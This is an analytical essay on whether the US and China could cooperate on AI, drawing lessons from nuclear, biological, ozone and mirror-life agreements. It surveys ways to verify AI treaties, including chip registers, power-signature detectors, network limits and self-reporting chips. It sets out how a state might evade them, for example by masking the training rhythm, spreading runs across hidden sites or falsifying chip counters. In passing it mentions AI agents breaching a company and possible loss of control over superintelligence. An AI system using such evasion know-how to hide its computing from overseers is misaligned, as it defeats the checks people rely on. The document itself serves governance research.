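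The dispute over inspectors came up again in later negotiations. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) describe the problem as a trade-off between transparency and security. An inspector who sees enough of a military base to rule out cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack on it. They find this problem in virtually every arms negotiation between the superpowers, and it explains why most Cold War agreements covered only weapons each side could monitor from outside.

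### Counting uranium and warheads

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Today nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 usually gets much of the credit. The United States and the Soviet Union promoted it together because neither wanted more nuclear powers. The treaty lets the five countries that had tested a bomb by then keep their weapons, in return for a promise to pursue disarmament. The other members, now more than 180, give up the right to build any and receive help with civilian nuclear power. They have complained ever since that the five have not kept their promise. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

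Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) make about 3,000 visits a year to check compliance by measuring nuclear material. They treat 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb. They have to go inside the plants because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for weapons. Governments accept inspections partly because nuclear plants are separate from the armed forces and other industries, so an inspector learns little about a country's tanks or its other factories. West German officials worried about industrial espionage, but also saw that inspections would show Moscow they were not building a bomb.

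This system failed in Iraq, where inspectors had visited only the sites that Iraq declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 they discovered a large secret weapons programme elsewhere, and the IAEA sought wider powers. Iraq obstructed later inspections even after it had ended the programme, which Coe and Vaynman attribute to a fear that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The failure in Iran was different. The IAEA knew in 2025 that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade, but knowing this did not settle what to do about it. In June, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

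The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their long-range missiles only after each had learned to count the other's. They discussed a freeze in 1964, but Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans asked to inspect both. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in underground silos that could be distinguished from civilian launch pads in satellite images, and in 1972 the two countries agreed to limits without inspectors. They never banned anti-satellite weapons, because almost any spacecraft that can approach another can also damage it. Soviet negotiators, for example, wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle.

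Under a 1987 treaty, the two sides went further and destroyed 2,692 medium-range missiles in front of each other's inspectors. Deeper cuts followed, and the number of nuclear warheads in the world fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. The United States also helped by buying 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from Russian weapons between 1993 and 2013, enough for roughly 20,000 warheads, and using it as fuel in American power stations.

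The last of these treaties, New START, ended on 5 February 2026. It had limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and that Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. President Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump ignored the offer. The world's two largest arsenals now have no cap for the first time in more than half a century.

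The American objection was mainly about China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quotes Thomas DiNanno, the State Department official responsible for arms control, who called a treaty with only one other nuclear power "simply inappropriate". China has more than 600 warheads and may have about 1,000 by 2030. It sees little reason to accept limits while the United States and Russia have about 4,000 each, or more than 5,000 counting retired warheads. Russia wants Britain and France included as well. A limit that suited two rivals became harder to keep when a third began to catch up, and any American and Chinese agreement on AI would probably face the same problem.

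On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi Jinping and Putin met in Shenzhen for the first summit of the three countries' leaders. Daily Sabah's *Trump, Xi, Putin end historic trilateral with 'peace declaration'* reports that they pledged a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They also declared that nobody can win a nuclear war. But Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that the declaration set no deadline or format for talks and did not commit anyone to a treaty.

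### Smallpox as a disease and as a weapon

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, a Soviet deputy health minister, proposed that the World Health Organization (WHO) eradicate it. An American doctor, Donald Henderson, led the intensified campaign that began in 1967, when there were at least 10 million cases that year. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

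The United States and the Soviet Union had little reason to disagree about eradicating smallpox, since neither gained from an outbreak in the other's territory. The arguments were mostly about money and whether eradication was possible. Health workers could check progress easily because smallpox causes an obvious rash and has no animal host, and they paid rewards to people who reported cases. The campaign was also cheap. Foreign donors spent about $98 million on it between 1967 and 1979, while the United States alone had been spending about $150 million a year to keep the disease out.

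During the same years the Soviet Union was preparing to use smallpox as a weapon. It had joined the United States and Britain in sponsoring the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned the development and stockpiling of biological weapons. The convention had no inspectors, and a member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet government expanded its programme under the cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, and eventually employed tens of thousands of people in it.

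In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States, said the Soviet programme had kept a stockpile of about 20 tonnes of smallpox. He also said he and his colleagues never believed the Americans had given up their own biological weapons. If others in Moscow thought the same, a trust dilemma was part of the problem, and inspections might have eased it.

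Eradication made smallpox more valuable as a weapon, because countries stopped vaccinating. The same government could therefore help eradicate the virus and prepare to spread it. When governments cooperate against a danger in one setting, that is weak evidence that they will show restraint in another where the danger is useful to them.

Diplomats spent years drafting an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss determined cheats and expose the secrets of drug companies and defence laboratories. A vaccine plant and a weapons plant can use the same equipment, and a few flasks of bacteria can grow into a stockpile. Biological laboratories are also spread throughout medicine and industry, unlike nuclear plants.

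### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the usual example of success. In 1974, two chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1985, British scientists reported a large seasonal hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. All countries faced a higher risk of skin cancer, but they disagreed over who should bear the cost. European governments were slow to accept deep cuts, and poorer countries saw no reason to give up cheap refrigeration to repair damage richer countries had caused.

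The negotiators gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply and, from 1991, a fund that has since paid out more than $4 billion. China and India joined only after other governments had promised the money. Members also stopped trading in CFCs with countries that stayed out, a penalty that grows as more countries join. Suppose a country would lose 10 by giving up CFCs, and 1 for each member that refuses to trade with it. It does better to stay out when there are 5 members and to join when there are 15. The protocol now has every member of the United Nations and has ended about 99 per cent of the production and use of the chemicals it covers. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

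Countries report their own production and trade, but independent scientists can check the total by sampling the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned chemical CFC-11 had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, where some factories were still making it or using it in insulating foam. Chinese authorities took action against the factories, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again. The cheating brought small profits to a few companies, so the government had little reason to defend it.

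### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks, and DNA of right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but it might escape immune systems, which recognise molecules partly by their shape. It might also escape the viruses and microbes that normally limit bacterial populations.

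In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating such organisms and published a 299-page technical report with their evidence. According to the Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several of them had long hoped to make mirror life themselves but changed their minds while doing the analysis. The group thought the ability to make it was at least a decade away. The danger remains uncertain. British scientific advisers pointed out that a reversed structure might help a bacterium evade the immune system but also make it worse at infecting cells.

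In July 2026 RAND published a strategy to stop anyone from creating mirror life. RAND's *Mirror Life* argues that the usual approach of watching a technology develop and then managing its harms would fail, because the first successful experiment might already be impossible to contain. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, the strategy starts with talks between the United States and other scientific powers, especially China. The strategy warns that a bloc of American allies acting alone could provoke the competition it was trying to avoid. Scientists and regulators met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem, according to kz24.news' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*. So far the campaign has produced proposals, such as refusing to fund research and screening orders for mirror-image DNA, but no treaty.

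Few people expect to profit from a mirror bacterium. Some scientists might still want to build one out of curiosity or because they reject the warnings, and a government might think it could control one as a weapon. Most of the commercial interest is in single mirror molecules, which could serve as long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. Drug companies can make these molecules without a living mirror cell. The disagreement is about the steps between mirror molecules and mirror cells. RBC-Ukraine's *Дзеркальне життя* singles out the mirror ribosome, a molecular machine that could make mirror proteins in quantity, as a direct step towards mirror life. If companies come to depend on the mirror ribosome, it will be harder to restrict.

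### How AI compares

The table rates each case on five conditions that seem to have helped rivals to cooperate. The ratings are judgements, and some are debatable.

| Case | Visible common harm | Little to gain by defecting | Cheap substitute | Countable objects | Payments or penalties | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes | No | No | Partly | Punishment only | Never took effect |
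| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Yes | For most members | Alliances, civilian reactors | Yes | Yes | Nine nuclear powers |
| US–Soviet limits and cuts | Yes | Yes, once each side could retaliate | Remaining weapons | Yes | Some | Lasted from 1972 to 2026 |
| Biological weapons | Partly | Not for the Soviet Union | Nuclear weapons | No | No | Large secret violation |
| Smallpox | Yes | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Yes | Eradicated |
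| Ozone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | About 99% phased out |
| Mirror bacteria | Predicted | For most | Mirror molecules | Not yet | Proposed | None built so far |

Seven cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially as the clearest successes met nearly all of them. Fear of the harm was present in almost every case, so it cannot explain why some efforts failed. In both failures, a major power had a lot to gain from the weapon, and no verification method was acceptable to both sides.

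The harm AI could do is only partly visible. Governments have seen AI agents break into a real company, Hugging Face, but nobody has seen people permanently lose control of a powerful system. The negotiators of 1946 had photographs of Hiroshima. However, the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria acted on a prediction. Smaller accidents may not do much to encourage cooperation. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* doubts that the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War made governments much readier for arms control.

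AI compares worst with earlier dangerous technologies in how much a country could gain by breaking an agreement. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, but they see no obvious point at which better AI stops being useful. War on the Rocks adds that some nuclear agreements rested on rivals accepting parity and mutual vulnerability, and that a race for a lasting monopoly may offer no similar basis for restraint.

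Coe and Vaynman's model shows how much this matters. Suppose a state has promised not to arm and lets in no inspectors. It can try to arm in secret at a cost of *k*. The attempt succeeds with probability λ and then becomes public, leaving the state better off by *G* than if the deal had simply collapsed. If the attempt fails, the rival's spies notice it with probability τ. *S* is what the two states together save by keeping the deal, and so the most that the rival can offer as a reward. If later payoffs count almost as much as present ones, the deal can hold when

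[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × *S* ≥ λ*G* − *k*

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. When λ is 0.1, *k* is 2, *S* is 20 and *G* is 100, cheating is worth 8, and the deal can hold if spies notice at least one failed attempt in three. If *G* rises to 250, cheating is worth 23, which is more than the whole reward, so the deal fails even if spies notice every failed attempt. But ending a dangerous race makes the deal more valuable. If *S* doubles to 40 while *G* is still 250, the deal can hold again if spies notice at least 53 per cent of failed attempts. For AI, *G* depends on how long a lead would last, and *S* depends on how likely a race is to end in loss of control.

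Narrow AI systems are a partial substitute for AGI, the most dangerous kind of AI. They can predict the shapes of proteins or read medical scans without being able to do most human work, much as mirror molecules offer many of the benefits of mirror biology without a living cell. But companies pursue AGI because they expect it to do almost any job, and no collection of narrow tools would give them that. A ban on AGI would therefore require companies to give up much more than refrigerator makers had to, since they only needed another gas that would keep food cold.

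Whether AI can be counted depends on what an agreement limits. Training the largest models takes many thousands of advanced chips, in buildings that use as much electricity as a city, and these are easier to find than flasks of bacteria. But a trained model is a file that anyone with access can copy, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of chips needed for a given ability. Civilian and military users also rely on the same chips, so an inspector in a data centre might see military secrets as well as those of many companies. In this respect, AI resembles biology more than nuclear power.

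Rewards and penalties look more promising, because a handful of companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them. Governments that control this supply could reward countries that join an agreement and cut off those that break it. But the United States already withholds its best chips from China to stay ahead, so it cannot use the threat of cutting them off, and offering them as a reward would strengthen its rival. China is also learning to make its own chips, so the offer will probably be worth less every year. Shared safety methods or access to medical discoveries would be safer but smaller rewards.

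On these ratings, AI is a harder case than ozone or smallpox. It is closer to the nuclear problem of 1946. Governments have better rewards and penalties available now, but private companies develop AI and the whole economy uses it. Zaidi and Dafoe mention one advantage over 1946, which is that the great powers and their publics now know much more about each other.

### Were the successes easy?

A sceptic can object that governments sign and keep the agreements that require little sacrifice, so past successes are no evidence about hard cases. The ozone agreement supports this objection. In 1988 the American Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would bring the United States about $3.6 trillion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion. If the United States had cut its CFCs alone, it would have paid the same and still gained about $1.4 trillion, so it did not face a prisoner's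 dilemma. Smallpox was easier still, since a single rich country could have paid the foreign share of the campaign out of what it saved on vaccination and border checks.

But some of the ease came from the agreement itself. In 1987 manufacturers did not have good replacements for every use of CFCs, and the prospect of a shrinking legal market gave them a reason to develop some. The trade ban and the fund made joining more attractive to countries that would otherwise have stayed out. Governments might do something similar for AI, for instance by paying for research into narrow systems, but they would find it much harder to reduce the military value of a lead.

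The nuclear agreements are better evidence that rivals can cooperate in hard cases, because they limited weapons that both superpowers considered vital. Arms control is possible even when relations are tense, according to War on the Rocks. In *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by New Books Network, Jane Vaynman argues that domestic political upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make an agreement with an adversary possible. Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985, two years before the missile treaty, fits her argument.

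The other objection is that states sometimes give up a weapon only after they have stopped wanting it, and people then credit the treaty. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, three years before the convention, partly because nuclear weapons made it unnecessary. South Africa dismantled its six atomic bombs before it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. That year the American and Soviet presidents withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons without a treaty or inspections, because the Cold War was ending and the weapons had lost their purpose. Many members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty never wanted a bomb.

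This explains part of the record, but not South Korea and Taiwan. Both joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, worked secretly towards a bomb, and stopped under pressure from the United States, which protected them and could threaten to withdraw its support. The 1987 missile treaty also covered weapons its parties still valued, including American missiles that had reached Europe only four years earlier. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating.

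The end of New START in February 2026 will provide another test. While the treaty was in force, nobody could tell whether its limit of 1,550 deployed warheads restrained the United States and Russia or merely matched what they wanted. If both now stay near that number, the treaty probably restrained them less than its supporters believed. If they load more warheads onto their existing missiles, which they could begin to do within months, it was a real restraint. Without inspections or data exchanges, however, each country will have to estimate the other's warhead count from outside.

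## Could an agreement on AI be checked, and what would joint governance cost?

A rival's AI capabilities would be harder to estimate from outside than its warheads. An agreement might have to cover chips and the data centres that house them, training runs that occupy thousands of chips for months, models that companies keep for their own use, and better algorithms, which leave no physical trace. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) breaks the task into four checks. Inspectors need to know that each country describes its large computing jobs accurately, that those jobs obey the rules, that known data centres are not also doing undeclared work, and that no large data centres are hidden.

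A government that wanted to cheat would do so where checks were weakest. If inspectors caught 90 per cent of violations at declared sites but only 30 per cent at hidden ones, it would build a hidden site. Baker and colleagues think states could eventually draw on six largely independent kinds of evidence: the chips' security features, network monitors, physical sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Their paper had not gone through formal peer review, and they accept that a determined state could probably get round the technical methods until researchers have improved them.

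### Registers and inspections

Governments can track new chips because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the memory that goes with them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits (Koopmanschap and Barten, *How to Catch a GPU*, 2026). Governments could register each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that a register of owners and locations could be ready in under a year.

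Such a register would miss chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is. Epoch AI had located the data centres of only 15 per cent of the chips, though it was looking only for large sites.

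Inspectors would visit declared data centres, count a random sample of chips, and install cameras and seals so that nobody could move the chips between visits. They could start with existing equipment. But governments would face the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

After counting the chips, inspectors still have to find out what they are being used for. One method is to account for the chips' time. Inspectors repeat random parts of the declared work on separate computers, check that the results match, and add up the hours. Ten thousand chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, 360,000 are missing. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's widely used H100 manages in practice, the missing hours are enough for about 5 × 10²³ operations. Two months of missing hours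 would be enough to train a model with 10²⁴ operations, the limit in one draft treaty. A lower limit would require more exact accounts. Both countries would also have to trust the computers that repeat the work, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

### Power and network traffic

When a data centre trains an AI model, its power use rises and falls about once a second, because the chips compute at high power and then exchange results at lower power. Chips that answer users' questions have no such regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks the training rhythm as it drifts, using only a meter on the cable into the building. In five-minute samples, it caught at least 96 per cent of the training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false alarm in 1 per cent of samples.

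Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the beat. Only one, drastically varying the amount of work in each step, defeated the detector. It hid up to 73 per cent of the five-minute samples, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87 per cent of the runs. In small tests, training this way needed 93 to 267 per cent more computing to reach the same result.

All the power readings in this study were simulated. Other machinery with a similar cycle would also set off the detector. Even at the stricter setting for day-long monitoring, with a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, inspectors watching 1,000 compliant data centres could expect about one false alarm a day. Power readings can help inspectors decide which sites to examine, but they don't show what a model can do.

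Network monitors could reveal more, because they sample the data passing between chips and can show whether it matches the declared work. Inspectors could also limit this traffic. During training, chips must constantly exchange large updates to the model, whereas a model answering questions sends out only text. Scher and Thiergart suggest letting, say, 128 chips communicate freely with one another while restricting their connection to the outside. Each group could then serve users but could not efficiently join a large training run. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could do this with small changes to existing technology, though newer training methods that need less communication would make the restriction less effective.

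### Chips that report on themselves

A chip could also report its own location. Several servers around the world send it a signal and time the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is no more than 1,500 kilometres from the server. The chip signs its reply with a secret digital key, but anyone who extracted the key could make another device reply in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips would keep their keys safe from the most capable states.

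Other security features could record which programs a chip has run. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) finds that a data centre's owner could switch off or falsify the usage counters that chips already have, unless the hardware prevented it. Building security into new chips would take at least two years, and those chips would need more than another year to make up most of the world's supply. Adding a sealed monitoring device to existing chips might take two to three years in all. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million insecure chips would cost $120 billion.

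The same features could help inspectors examine unreleased models, which matters because Fudenberg and Koh found that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. A secure chip can run an agreed test on a secret model and release only the result, without showing the model to the inspector or the questions to the company. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried a version of this with Anthropic. But the inspector must still be sure that the company has submitted its strongest model and that the test would reveal a dangerous ability.

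### Whistleblowers and spies

Whistleblowers can report things that no sensor detects, such as a secret model or a new algorithm. Governments could set up protected reporting channels and start interviewing staff almost immediately. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or frightened they are. The Soviet Union hid much of its biological weapons programme despite the programme's huge workforce.

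Intelligence agencies can monitor a country without its permission. Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment, and spies and hackers may learn what goes on inside. But a government may be unwilling to reveal how it knows about a violation, which makes it hard to convince anyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. In one test, an automatic system that searched satellite images found every site above that threshold and missed all the smaller ones.

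### A training run split across hidden sites

Suppose a country breaks an agreement by training a model on 10,000 undeclared chips for 100 days. At the earlier rate, the chips could perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations. If the distance between the chips halves that total, 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations remain, about four times what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The table draws on Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis of what outsiders could see.

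| Arrangement | Power per site | Visible signs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 site with 10,000 chips | 10 MW | Large cooling plant, unusual on a building of that size |
| 10 sites with 1,000 chips each | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 sites with 100 chips each | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites would probably find the single site unless the country disguised it. Electricity records would be little help in finding the smallest sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use similar amounts of power. The sites would have to exchange data during training, but *Beyond Training* (2026) warns that newer methods can make each site's traffic look like ordinary computing.

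A chip register would have a better chance of detecting the project. Inspectors would notice if the country had bought the 10,000 chips after the register began and never sent them to a declared data centre. They might miss the project if it used older chips, since the million or so unaccounted for would be enough for 100 such projects.

Splitting the run also creates more chances for someone to talk, because each site needs deliveries, repairs and people who know it exists. If each site has an independent 2 per cent chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 18 per cent with ten sites and 87 per cent with a hundred. In practice, the chances would not be independent, because one security service would guard all the sites. Even if inspectors found a single container, it might look like a minor offence. They would need to connect it to the rest, perhaps through purchase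 records or the engineers who ran the project.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if this kind of training keeps improving, large runs could become physically undetectable within a decade. It also cites a sceptic, Mueller, who considers AI just another use of distributed computing and thinks governing it would require unrealistic control over computers in general.

### Where to set the limit

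Campaigners have been drafting treaties for several years. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrowed from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes superintelligence could cause human extinction, published a more detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with more than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. An executive council led by the United States and China would run the agreement, and members could respond to violations with sanctions or, as a last resort, by disrupting the prohibited project.

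Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how large a dangerous training run would be. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four set a limit on training, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the earlier rate, a run of 10²⁷ operations takes about 290,000 chips for 100 days, while a run of 10²⁴ takes about 290 chips for the same time. Inspectors have a good chance of finding the larger run but could easily miss the smaller one. A high limit is therefore easier to enforce but permits more dangerous models.

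Better algorithms make this choice harder every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, in a little over six years, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would take 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues would therefore also ban research that leads towards superintelligence. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for it, few enough for governments to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods. They would find the research ban the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a few researchers can develop an idea without a large computer.

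The 2026 open letter "Pacing the Frontier" urges the US government to start by supporting an international effort to develop the tools that countries would need to pace advanced AI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. Judging by Baker and colleagues' list of unsolved problems, the effort might include tamper-proof enclosures, sensors, network monitors, computers that both sides trust, and experts paid to try to defeat them all. A government that has not decided whether to limit AI still has a reason to fund this work, because the tools would take years to develop if it waited until it had decided. The tools might also benefit supporters of competition. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers used its chips, it could sell chips to more countries without helping foreign armies.

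### From an incident channel to a moratorium

Scher and colleagues would begin with measures to build confidence and transparency, and work up to the full treaty. The table lists the agreements from least to most demanding.

| Agreement | What governments promise | What others need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | To warn each other of serious accidents and attacks | Very little |
| Common safety standard | To test models and take the same precautions | That companies test their real models, including internal ones |
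| Limit on training | To stop runs above an agreed size | Chips, large data centres and hidden sites |
| Moratorium | To stop all progress towards superintelligence | The same, plus smaller sites and research |

The United States and China announced a channel in 2026 for warning each other about incidents. It needs little checking because each country benefits from the warnings it receives, even if the other withholds some. Checking a safety standard could begin with whistleblowers and tests on secure chips. Checking a limit on training would also require the register, inspections and a way to find hidden sites.

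### Power and incumbents

An international body that could shut down data centres would have great power over every economy that relied on AI. Its members might use that power against rivals or their own critics, and if the United States and China led the body, they could run it as a cartel. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but argue that the present course is worse because a private company may build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. This argument carries weight with people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it would see the international body as a definite danger and a small group controlling a superintelligence as a speculative one.

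As safeguards, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors monitor only users of thousands of chips and that several parties have to approve any shutdown. Inspectors could also see which chips a country had authorised, but could not veto the decision. An incident channel gives nobody this kind of power, and a safety standard gives some of it to whoever writes the tests. The danger is greatest with a moratorium on MIRI's terms, because monitoring would begin at 17 chips and extend to researchers.

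Fudenberg and Koh also report Doctorow and Horowitz's warning that government intervention could mainly protect established firms and their profits. For example, a safety standard that required $20 million of tests would add 2 per cent to the cost of a $1 billion project but 40 per cent to the cost of a $50 million one. Exempting small projects would help newcomers only until they grew large enough to challenge the leaders. A limit on training could protect incumbents even more. MIRI's draft agreement would let people keep using current AI, so a company that had already trained a model above the limit could keep selling it, while a new competitor could not train a comparable one.

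Supporters of a limit reply that it also stops the leading companies from training the larger models their plans depend on. Governments could pay for small firms' tests, or require companies to share access to their best models. Baker and colleagues think inspectors could verify this sharing. The leading companies' support for pacing does not settle the matter, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model even firms that care only about profit can gain from slowing down together.

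### Delay, cheating and exclusion

Roussel and colleagues quote the American Enterprise Institute's warning that a moratorium would "delay innovation, empower bureaucracies, and hand an enormous advantage to China". The think tank was criticising a pause by the United States alone. If China paused too, China would gain much less, but people would still wait longer for medical treatments and higher incomes. Scher and colleagues would allow existing models and narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which would preserve some of the benefits but not those that require a more capable general system.

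The harm from a delay depends on what AI would have achieved in that time. If a ten-year moratorium delays treatments that would have saved a million lives a year, 10 million people die who would have been saved. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the moratorium must reduce the chance of everyone dying by more than 0.125 percentage points to be worthwhile. If AI would instead have prevented all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, the moratorium leads to 600 million deaths and the reduction must exceed 7.5 points. Either reduction would last only if researchers used the time to make AI safer. An incident channel would not delay AI, and a safety standard might delay each model by the length of its tests.

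Any limit also puts an honest country at a disadvantage to one that cheats, as the Soviet breach of the Biological Weapons Convention showed. Inspections reduce this problem, but a country can also leave an agreement openly and resume training on the chips it has kept. Scher and colleagues admit that others might then have little time to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could give other countries a decade or more of warning, but would also take away AI that people already use. A country can reduce its risk by keeping its own safety research and computing capacity ready, though its rival may see this as preparation to abandon the agreement.

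Most countries have no company near the frontier and would live under rules written by those that do. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China to offer these countries security and access to computing if they join, and to sanction those that refuse. They argue that an agreement between the two alone would last only until the next country caught up, probably within a couple of years. The council could later admit states with significant power or influence over AI, but states with neither would still be left out.

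Scher and Thiergart reply that chips can sit in a few countries while people everywhere use them over the internet. Countries without chips would then get the benefits of AI but have no control over the supply, and a country that rented all its computing power could lose it in a political dispute. Giving these countries seats on the council and guaranteed access would make a limit fairer, though each new voting member would make it harder to change the rules quickly. An incident channel could include them from the start, since they don't need their own chips to receive a warning.

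## Can states compete over AI and still cooperate against catastrophe?

The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 did not require either country to give up the race for the lead in AI. Its supporters think the two can compete for the best models, the most chips and the strongest armed forces while working together on the dangers that threaten both. Schelling similarly argued that enemies at war can share an interest in limiting the fighting. The difficulty with AI is that the same model, chip or research method is often useful both for competing and for reducing shared dangers.

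### The case for doing both

As President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan worked to keep the United States ahead in AI while his government negotiated with China about the dangers. In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), he defends that policy and argues that fierce competition makes talks more urgent. As both armed forces use AI to make decisions faster, people have less time to catch mistakes, and an AI system might start or escalate a conflict that neither government wanted.

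Some of the dangers Sullivan lists come from outside the US-China rivalry. Terrorists could use AI to attack power grids or design a pathogen, and a powerful system might pursue goals its makers never intended. China would gain nothing from America's loss in such cases. Robert Wright thought that shared dangers might one day replace the outside enemies that had pushed earlier societies together, and a terrorist group with a new pathogen would literally be an outside enemy.

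Sullivan does not expect AI governance to copy nuclear arms control. Private companies lead American AI development, so a president who promises restraint has to persuade several competing firms to cooperate. Nuclear negotiators also knew roughly what the weapons could do, whereas experts disagree about whether superintelligence is a few years away or AI will take decades to spread. He thinks governments should start at once, because the nuclear rules took years to devise.

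Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, recommend a similar "dual-track" policy because they expect China to acquire very powerful AI whatever the United States does. China has enough skilled engineers, they argue, and export controls can only delay its access to computing power. If they are right, even a permanent American lead would leave Americans exposed to an accident in a Chinese laboratory. They think the two countries share an interest in avoiding the most extreme outcomes, above all extinction, but conflict over relative gains and the distribution of power.

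Brundage and Werner also want the United States to reassure China's leaders that it will not use AI to threaten their rule. Leaders who feared this might neglect safety, rush to build enormous data centres or even go to war. The United States could show good faith by paying to fix security flaws in open-source software, which would protect everyone. But a president cannot easily prove that a successor won't use an American lead in AI against the Communist Party. Amodei's 2024 plan for a democratic coalition has the same weakness.

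In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang rely less on reassurance and combine competition with deterrence and non-proliferation. States would compete for economic and military strength, for instance by making more chips at home. They would deter bids for dominance by threatening to sabotage them. They would also keep dangerous chips and models away from terrorists, much as they guard uranium. Each state has its own reason to do this, so non-proliferation could begin without a treaty.

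Deterrence by sabotage is hard to combine with an incident channel. If governments expect secret attacks on their AI projects, a government that reports an accident may be covering up an attack, and one that suffers an accident may mistake it for sabotage. Deterrence between states also does nothing to control an AI that has already escaped its makers. In a November 2026 essay quoted in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, found it "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people.

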